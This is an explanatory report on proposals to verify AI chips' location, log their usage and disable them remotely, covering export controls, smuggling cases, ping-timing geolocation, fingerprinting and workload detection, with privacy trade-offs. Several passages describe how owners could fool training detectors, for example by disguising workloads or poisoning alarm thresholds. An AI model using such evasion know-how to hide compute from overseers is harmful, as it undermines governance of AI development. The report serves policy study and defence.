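# Location Verification, Usage Logging and Remote Disabling of AI Chips: Surveillance and Control Concerns

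## What are location verification, usage logging and remote disabling, and why were they proposed?

Location verification, usage logging and remote disabling would let someone other than the owner of an artificial intelligence (AI) chip check or enforce a rule about the chip after its sale. AI chips are the expensive processors on which companies build and run AI. Location verification checks that a chip is where it should be, for example through an inspector's visit or a measurement over the internet. Usage logging records what a chip computes, or enough about it to show whether the owner kept to a rule. Remote disabling, which critics often call a kill switch, means stopping or slowing a chip from afar, or withholding a permission it needs to run. Researchers call any of these functions an on-chip governance mechanism when it is built into the chip's own hardware or low-level software.

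The proposals arose from US efforts to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Smugglers have moved large numbers of these chips there in violation of US export rules, and members of Congress responded in 2025 by introducing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Opponents fear that such functions would expose lawful owners to surveillance and give governments, manufacturers or hackers power over other people's computers.

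### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on enormous blocks of numbers at once. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres. GPUs were first made to draw video-game images, and consumer versions still do. Data-centre versions train and run large AI models. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the distinction between consumer and data-centre GPUs as central to the scope of the Chip Security Act. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design such chips, and firms such as Super Micro and Dell build them into servers. The best-known buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run data centres around the world and rent out computing power. Smaller cloud companies, AI laboratories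 and universities also buy them. Because so many customers rent, a chip's owner and user are often different companies, sometimes in different countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a gradual if uneven tightening since then. The main tool is the licence, which is government permission for a transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item's classification, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose. The most advanced chips fall in category 3A090, and computers containing them fall in 4A090.

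US-made items remain subject to the rules however many times their owners resell them, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, which defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, a Malaysian company that buys a server from California would re-export it by shipping it to Shenzhen, or make an in-country transfer by selling it to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. Either step may need a US licence, even though neither party is American.

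US export policy has recently loosened in some ways and tightened in others. According to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and BIS adopted a case-by-case licence review in January. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, then added a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also requires a licence for chips that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is, so taking on a new customer can mean an operator needs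 a licence even if its chips stay where they are.

### Smuggling and the search for missing chips

BIS has few means of finding a chip once it is abroad. It had just six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. The paper also gives an early estimate of smuggling into China, with a median of about 140,000 chips in 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

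The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from cases journalists reported, including a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, but thought the sellers' stock figures were unreliable.

A later estimate is higher, partly because it covers more time and uses a different unit. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one. Counting individual chips, Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 169,000, fairly close to the CNAS figure. Because Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method and some of its inputs, the two figures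 support each other less than independent estimates would.

Epoch AI also added up the publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up roughly nine-tenths of that sum, and the Megaspeed part is in dispute. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, which was generally legal at the time. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the sum would fall to about 170,000. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

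Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets this gap as another possible sign of smuggling.

Nvidia considers smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. An amount that is minor for a seller can therefore still be a serious problem for a policy aimed at one country. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown,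 and the evidence supports both claims.

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US government charged three people linked to Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and posed as the servers' final user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

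Prosecutors say that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off and reattach serial-number stickers. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Other cases have followed. On 1 October federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

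### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

Most of the technical proposals are based on a check that depends on a secret inside the real chip. A replica could not pass this check, even if it had the right sticker to pass a visual inspection.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic operation, such as its speed and its communication with the rest of the server. The maker can issue new versions, but a chip normally accepts firmware only if it carries the maker's digital signature. The maker creates the signature with a private signing key, a long secret number. The chip checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone alters the firmware, the check fails. This protects owners from malicious software, but it also lets whoever holds the signing key decide which new firmware the chip will accept, long after the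 sale.

Attestation uses the same mathematics in the other direction. The chip now holds the private key in a protected module called the hardware root of trust, and the maker keeps a record of each chip's public key. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an opinion piece in favour of the Chip Security Act, Dorsey (2026) says that advanced chips already have this feature.

Suppose an inspector wants to check that GPU number 1234, listed on an invoice, exists and is running. The inspector's computer sends a random number, such as 583201, to the chip's server. The chip combines that number with a fingerprint of its current firmware, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. The inspector's computer then checks the signature against the public key on record for chip 1234. If they match, the genuine chip produced the reply after receiving the number, and the fingerprint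 shows which firmware it was running. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because it would contain a different number.

The reply does not show where the chip is. A smuggler could leave a small computer in the warehouse that forwards the challenge to the real server in Shenzhen and relays the answer. Some proposals therefore time the reply, because it takes longer to arrive from farther away. The exchange also does not reveal who is using the chip or for what. It works only if the chip has power and a network connection, and CSIS points out that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply does not prove that a chip was smuggled. In the Super Micro case, inspectors might have learned as much by asking someone to switch on a few servers. The case is therefore strong evidence for better inspections, but less so for building the check into the chip.

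### From reporting a location to changing what a chip can do

The three functions can be roughly ranked by how much power they give an outsider over a chip, from least to most. Location verification lets the outsider learn where the chip is, usage logging lets them learn what it does, and remote disabling lets them change what it can do.

| Function | What an outside party gains | What the function can do without |
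|---|---|---|
| Location verification | An approximate position for the chip | Any record of the chip's work |
| Usage logging | Information about the work, from a rough total of computation to detailed records | A position, or any power to intervene |
| Remote disabling | The ability to stop or slow the chip | Any report about position or work |

A chip can have one of these mechanisms without the others. Engineers could design a chip that stops working when a dated permission expires, without ever sending data to anyone, or one that keeps a log for an inspector to read on site. Geofencing, which makes a chip's functions depend on its location, combines a location check with a form of disabling.

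However, firmware that the maker can replace and a secret key inside the chip are useful for all three functions. A company that has built a location check has therefore done some of the work for the other two, although it would still have to write, sign and distribute firmware for them, and some designs would need new hardware.

Which function a regulator wants depends on the rule it has to enforce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes verifying a chip's location from verifying its user and its use. A location check can help enforce a ban on shipping chips to China, but it is little help with the November 2026 rule on data centres, which concerns customers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection to tracking in general, pointing out that a GPU in Singapore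 could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A regulator would need the operator's customer records or some form of usage logging to tell these apart. A change in export rules can thus create pressure to move beyond location verification to more intrusive functions, even if the officials involved only want to stop diversion to China.

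### Surveillance and outside control

Location checks and usage logs mainly raise concerns about surveillance, because they could reveal things a lawful owner or customer would rather keep private, such as where their machines are, when they run and what they are working on. Remote disabling mainly raises concerns about outside control, because it could let someone else stop or weaken a computer that its owner paid for and depends on. A buyer might reasonably tolerate one of these risks and refuse the other.

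In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims, which they traced to US experts, that someone could track users through the chips or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor.

That dispute was about the chip's technical capabilities. Arguments about legal authority are separate, but people often use one kind of argument to answer the other. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, calls concerns about government surveillance unfounded because companies would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if there were credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Even if that is true of this bill, a later law could require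 more from the same chips.

Some location tracking has begun without a legal mandate. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quoted a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips. The trackers did not rely on any function in the chip or require a new law. By May 2026, according to Dorsey, Nvidia was offering customers an optional location monitoring service. Dorsey complained that no law required customers to use it.

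## What does a location check reveal about a chip's owner?

A single location check shows only that a particular chip was switched on, at a certain network address, within some distance of a server. Checks on thousands of chips over several years would reveal far more about the owner, including where a company keeps its computers, roughly how many it runs and when it moves them. How much the checks reveal depends mostly on how many servers take part, how often they check the chips and who keeps the results.

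Most of the debate concerns ping-based location verification, which adds a stopwatch to attestation.

### Timing a signed reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, set out a protocol that several later proposals build on. A landmark server, which is an ordinary computer at a known place, starts a clock when it sends its random number and stops it when the chip's signed reply arrives. It then converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

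distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − known processing time) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. IAPS sets the speed at about 200,000 km per second, the speed of light in optical fibre. It suggests 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum, as a stricter alternative that no adversary could beat. Each millisecond of round-trip travel therefore allows 100 km of distance in fibre, or 150 km in a vacuum. The processing time is the time the chip needs to produce its signature. A careful operator subtracts only the shortest time a real chip could take, because subtracting too much would make the chip seem closer than it is.

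An owner can make a chip's reply late by holding it back or routing it indirectly, and ordinary congestion often has the same effect. This delay widens the circle around the landmark in which the chip could be. It can't make a distant chip look near, because no signal travels faster than light. A quick reply can therefore show that a chip is outside China. If the reply is slow, the chip may be in Shenzhen or on a bad connection in Penang, and the check can't tell which.

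### A worked example

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives researcher Erich Grunewald's example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. The chip's reply arrives after 9 milliseconds, and signing takes the chip at least 1 millisecond, so the signal travelled for at most 8 milliseconds, or 4 each way. The chip is therefore within 800 km of Singapore if the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, and within 1,200 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

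The nearest Chinese province to Singapore is the island of Hainan, whose southern coast is roughly 2,000 km away. Light in a vacuum needs 13.3 milliseconds for the round trip (2 × 2,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second). If a signal spends less than about 13 milliseconds travelling to the chip and back, the chip cannot be in Hainan or in mainland China, which is farther away. China also controls some small islands in the South China Sea that are closer, but they are unlikely places for a large data centre. At fibre speed the limit would be 20 milliseconds. The chip in Kuala Lumpur is well within either limit.

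The same reply does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,200 km of Singapore. A check using one landmark can therefore show whether a chip is in China and still leave its owner a lot of privacy.

It is harder to clear an honest owner when the chip is closer to China. IAPS considered a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. Published ping data gave a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip at most 933 km from the landmark, too close to be in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would have been 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance 4,848 km, so the chip would have failed the check. But if the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the maximum for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 km, which reaches as far as Shanghai,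 and an honest owner in Tokyo would fail too. IAPS expected this stricter assumption to cause such failures often, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark nearer the chip would help, but it would also reveal the chip's position more exactly.

### More landmarks and more frequent checks

When several landmarks time the same chip, it must be in the area where all their circles overlap. If a signal took half a millisecond to travel from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur to the chip and back, the chip would be within 75 km of the landmark, even if the signal moved at the speed of light in a vacuum. This would place the chip in Malaysia and narrow the search to one metropolitan region with a limited number of data centres.

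Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented GPUs using public measurement servers. With timings for 30 servers, the tightest circle around a machine in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine distant cities but not Reykjavik. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. One probe gave a physically impossible result, apparently because its registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre that its provider had named, and the nearest probe alone limited the distance to 79 km. Almost as many probes placed a machine with an older V100 only within 270 km, because the nearest usable probe was farther away. These were single measurements of machines whose claimed locations the researchers knew,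 so they do not give an error rate, but they suggest that having one server or probe nearby matters more than having many.

Other estimates vary with the landmark coverage they assume. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. An undated implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and a similar accuracy in the United States with 450. IAPS cites one algorithm with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed.

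A location check accurate to 20 miles may be enough to identify a chip's building from a public list of data centres, if only one in the area is large enough. In Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, the same check may not show which country the chip is in.

The proposed networks have also grown. In 2024 IAPS thought several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is still cheap for Nvidia or the US government. The bigger network would be harder to deceive and would also locate honest owners more precisely.

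More frequent checks also build a history of each chip. IAPS points out that a sudden change in a chip's usual ping time may mean someone has moved it, even if the system cannot work out where. In the *Location Verification for AI Chips* outline, each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest, and the system compares results over hours or days before flagging a chip, so that one bad reading does not start an investigation. This protects owners from false accusations, but it requires keeping records about them for longer.

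Smugglers need time to remove servers from a data centre, ship them abroad and reinstall them, so weekly checks would probably catch most large diversions about as well as checks every minute. The extra checks would mostly record routine events at the business, such as repairs, power cuts and the arrival of new equipment.

### What the operator learns besides distance

The operator of a location system would also learn or hold several other kinds of information:

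- The chip's identity. The key normally stays the same for the chip's whole life, so an operator can connect records from different cities and different owners. IAPS compares this kind of check to the unique number that every mobile phone sends when it joins a network, which lets operators block stolen phones.
- Its network address. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* outline has the first landmark pass this address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location. An address often points to a particular internet provider or data-centre company. Owners cannot easily hide it behind a relay, because the detour would make the reply slower.
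- The times when it is online. Across a whole fleet, missing replies could reveal an outage or show that a company has bought more chips than it is using.
- The owner's name, if there is a register. IAPS describes a central register that would hold each chip's serial number, its buyer and the place or country where it is installed. BIS might keep such a register.

Part of this exposure already exists. Alpay and Alpay located the B200 machine by timing connections to an open port, using public probes and no signing key. Anyone can attempt the same measurement on a machine that accepts connections from the internet if they know its address. A signed reply adds proof of which chip is there, and the register identifies its owner. A leak of the register would therefore harm most owners more than a leak of ping times.

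Combining records can also give some indication of how chips are used. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for large groups of chips active in one region, which might be training an AI model, and even roughly estimate the model's size. It says this would be impractical unless the system could locate chips to within several kilometres, which is more precise than CSET thinks possible. An official with a register would not need such precision, because the register would already list how many chips each company had in each place. The estimate would still be crude, since chips that are online may be idle or working for many different customers.

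### GPS, inspections and company declarations

GPS would locate a chip much more precisely, typically to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and people can fake them cheaply. *Location Verification for AI Chips* still suggests adding authenticated satellite signals near the borders of restricted countries, where timing may not be precise enough. Owners there would have to install antennas and reveal their chips' location far more precisely.

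In its September 2026 assessment, CSET judged the alternatives on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explained the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Tavenner. The team looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, network connections and ping. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million cost scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

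CSET is still fairly lukewarm about the method. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says that significant shortcomings limit the method's value and have received too little attention. It expects location checks to produce leads for inspectors to follow up and to make smuggling more expensive. CSET prefers pings, but none of its four criteria measures intrusiveness, so pings may not be the least intrusive option for owners.

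Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 IAPS survey of near-term methods rates how intrusive each method is and describes what inspectors would ask for. The table combines these ratings with what an owner would have to show.

| Method | Effectiveness and access, as rated by IAPS | What the owner exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | High; not invasive | Rough position, identity and network address, at every check |
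| On-site inspection | High; invasive | Exact position, serial numbers, floor plan and inventory, on the day of the visit |
| Fixed cameras | Medium; relatively invasive, but only for setup | Views of the server rooms for as long as the cameras run |
| Request to return a chip | High; relatively invasive | The chip itself, while inspectors examine it |
| Export documents | Low; not invasive | Contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records |

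The survey rates the access that each method requires. Pings score well because nobody has to enter the building, but the rating is a poor guide to how much information builds up over the years. An inspector may learn more in an afternoon than a landmark server records in a month, though the server keeps recording after the inspector leaves. An owner who mainly wants to keep strangers out of the server room should prefer pings, and one who worries about a permanent record might prefer an occasional visit.

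Under a chip-return scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. IAPS argues that the burden would be small, citing a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The method needs no network connection and creates no log of when chips are online. But it needs a central register, and a buyer abroad may dislike handing hardware to a foreign embassy.

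A company's own declaration is the least intrusive evidence and the easiest to falsify. In the Super Micro case, a company allegedly posed as the final user. Under the Chip Security Act, periodic on-site audits could replace pings in data centres without an internet connection, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A sensitive facility could then stay offline, but it would have to let an auditor in. Pings also cannot find chips in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS acknowledges, so some documents or inspections will probably be needed.

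### Recognising a chip without a key

Ping-based checks work only if no other machine can use the chip's key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and advanced equipment might extract the key and let another machine answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes many parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a pattern that differs between chips. The verifier supplies a new starting number, or seed, that changes the pattern, so an old answer can't be reused.

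They tested the idea on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each GPU ran the program 10 times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprint and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

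This is a good result for chips of the same model, but 24 is a tiny number compared with a fleet of 100,000. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature. Timing is also a problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds while the signal's journey takes milliseconds. Someone who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km of distance in fibre. For now the method looks more useful for confirming which chip is answering than for measuring how far away it is.

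Alpay and Alpay use memory timings to recognise the GPU and, separately, network timings to locate it. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, the memory-timing fingerprint stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use. Their program also distinguished that card from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but this comparison involved only two chips of different models. They rely on earlier work for the claim that such methods can distinguish chips of the same model.

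Fingerprints also raise a privacy problem. Nobody can replace a chip's fingerprint the way they could replace a key, and both programs run as ordinary software without special permissions. Tee and Happel adapted theirs from a technique that other researchers had published in 2025 as a privacy risk to people browsing the web. Some websites can run code on a visitor's graphics chip, so a tool that helps an inspector recognise a smuggled H200 could also help someone else recognise a private individual's computer.

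### Does the method protect privacy?

Supporters often say that a location check reveals little about a chip's owner. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), that a check would reveal nothing about the customer's work and "not even where exactly the chip is". IAPS wrote in 2024 that the mechanisms it discussed would not allow "any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", because owners would be making verifiable claims about their own chips.

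A single location check reveals nothing about the customer's work, since the signed reply contains none of the customer's data or models. It reveals only a rough location if the landmark servers are few and far away, but every server added nearby makes the estimate more precise.

Whether the monitoring is unilateral depends on what happens to an owner who refuses. *Location Verification for AI Chips* outlines a system in which owners would open their firewalls to the landmarks, with legal penalties to encourage compliance, and it considers slowing or deactivating chips that fail verification. Participation under those conditions would not be voluntary. IAPS left open what oversight would keep such a system from infringing civil liberties.

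Whoever runs the landmarks could misuse the data. If BIS ran them, a government would hold the records directly. If Nvidia ran them, as it runs its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, the records would go to a company that sells to the chip's owner and sometimes competes with it. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single entity to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. That would make it harder for a reseller to lose track of chips on purpose, but it would also make that entity a very attractive target for hackers and spies, and expose its records to subpoenas.

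The operator could disclose only whether a chip was in a given region. *ProLoc* (2024), a system designed for location proofs in general, shows how this might work. The verifier names a region and a time, and the system returns a signed "true" if it can prove that the device was there and "false" if it cannot. A device can request proofs only about itself. The verifier learns nothing more, but the system uses the location histories of nearby devices, so the owner has to trust whoever runs it. The region also has to be fixed in advance, because a verifier who could keep choosing new regions would soon find the building. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of 1,024 areas.

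*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a separate security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor could calculate its own position and certify only that it was in an allowed area, or deliberately add a delay so that nearby landmarks could not locate it too precisely. This would be much better for the owner than trusting an operator's promise, especially since anyone could inspect the design. But it needs new hardware, and the landmarks would still receive a network address whenever the processor contacted them.

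*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that lets a device prove it was in an allowed place without revealing which, and mentions export controls on GPUs as a possible use. The device encrypts its replies to the verifiers and mixes them with dummy ones, timed so that it could be at any of the places under consideration. It gives the proof later. The result is mathematical and far from practical use in a data centre. Security against several cheaters working together generally requires quantum communication, and the proof of privacy assumes that the verifiers follow the rules, which a suspicious owner would doubt.

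Older research on private location proofs often aimed to keep people's identities separate from their whereabouts. *Internet Location Verification* (2018), a thesis on checking the location of internet users, describes systems that do this so that nobody can learn, for example, that a certain person regularly visits a hospital. An export regulator cannot fully accept that separation, because it has to know which chip is missing.

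More simply, an operator could discard the ping times and network address once a chip passed and keep only the date and the result. That would leave little for anyone to steal or demand later, but it would destroy the baseline needed to detect when a chip has moved. Owners would also need an outside audit to know that the operator had deleted the records.

IAPS accepts that well-resourced adversaries could probably mislead a timing system, but compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses some messages. IAPS and the *Location Verification for AI Chips* outline suggest countermeasures including more landmarks near sensitive places, a central register, and routing information from internet providers. Each would make smuggling harder but would also give the operator more information about owners who have done nothing wrong. A system that only had to show that chips were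 outside China could do without much of this, at least in places as far from China as Kuala Lumpur.

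## What could usage logging reveal about the work a chip does?

Usage logging could reveal anything from how much arithmetic a chip has done to the contents of the AI model it was training. Some designs show an inspector almost nothing but still create exposure, because they require the owner to keep detailed records for later checks. Those records can be far more sensitive than a chip's location. Researchers often call the general idea "workload verification", a phrase that also appears in legislation.

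### Why some rules need more than a location

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer questions. A location check cannot show which of the two a chip is doing, but some rules depend on the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives the example of a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

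*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that an Nvidia H100 does 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 116 days. A regulator who knew only where the chips were could not tell whether they had been used for those four months to train one very large model or to answer customers' questions.

Governments might want similar evidence about each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers an agreement to ban training runs above a certain size, using size as a rough guide to risk. Either side might gain by cheating, so each would want to check on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a commercial reason, which is that US officials might not need to ban chip sales to whole countries if they could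 verify what buyers did with the chips.

Usage logs would help less in enforcing the November 2026 export rule on Chinese customers, because a chip does the same arithmetic whoever rents it. The cloud provider's rental records alone might be enough to identify those customers.

### Counting operations and hours

The simplest log is a running total of a chip's activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter in the chip that counts clock cycles or another sign of activity. The chip signs the total with its private key, so the owner cannot change it without being detected. An inspector could add up the totals for a data centre and check whether the sum is large enough to include a forbidden training run.

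Usage totals contain nothing about a customer's data, but hourly totals would show when a customer was busy. A competitor might infer from two months of heavy use that an AI company had trained a new model, and roughly how large the project was. A total reported every three months would reveal less and could still show that an owner was far below a threshold.

The count cannot show whether a chip was training an AI model or computing a weather forecast. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that owners might tamper with the meter or spread one training run across several data centres. To catch a split run, an inspector would have to combine records from many companies, including records of customers who had done nothing wrong.

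### Recognising training by its physical signs

Nvidia's chips already report basic readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and used them to build a program that recognises training. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it labelled about 3% of other work as training. In a fleet of 10,000 chips doing no training, a single check would wrongly flag about 300, though a real monitor would combine many checks.

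Rahman and Tajdari call the method privacy-preserving because it does not access code, data or weights. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when an opponent who had studied an earlier version of the program used a trick that was new to the current version. An owner who controls the machine's software could also report false readings, so the method would need protected hardware.

An external sensor avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a light form of training with inference. Their improved detector caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule based on the brief dip in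 power when the chip updates the model's weights.

Detailed measurements can reveal more than the type of work a chip does. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals. But their own detector worked almost as well when they cut the recording rate from 10 million samples a second to about 39,000. An inspector could therefore discard most of the detail and still recognise training.

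In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the inspector first records the work that the owner has declared, and a monitor then flags anything that looks different. On one GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

This method requires the owner to declare everything in advance. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. New software installed for a lawful purpose might set off the same kind of alarm. A dishonest owner could also exploit the way the alarm level is set. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set it made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely.

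In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work by its power use if a state was trying to hide it. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but they come from small tests in which the same researchers did both the hiding and the detecting. An alarm also doesn't prove a violation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), five kinds of non-training work, including requests that arrived in regular waves, scored as training in at least 97% of recordings.

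### Measuring or recording traffic

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates. Chips that answer questions in text need much less contact with chips outside their own group. An inspector can therefore learn something about which kind of work chips are doing from the amount of traffic, without reading any of it.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the traffic between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the updates for a large training run. An inspector would need to see the cabling but not the code, and would learn little beyond the size of each group. The main technical doubt is whether new training methods will make large training runs possible over slow connections.

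Recording the content of the traffic is much more intrusive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that monitors every cable into and out of a data centre. The device sends the inspector only hashes, which are short fingerprints that anyone with the data can recompute but nobody can feasibly turn back into the data. The operator keeps the full traffic and, if the inspector challenges a hash, submits the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

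Few checks are necessary. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random challenges would find at least one false record with 96% probability.

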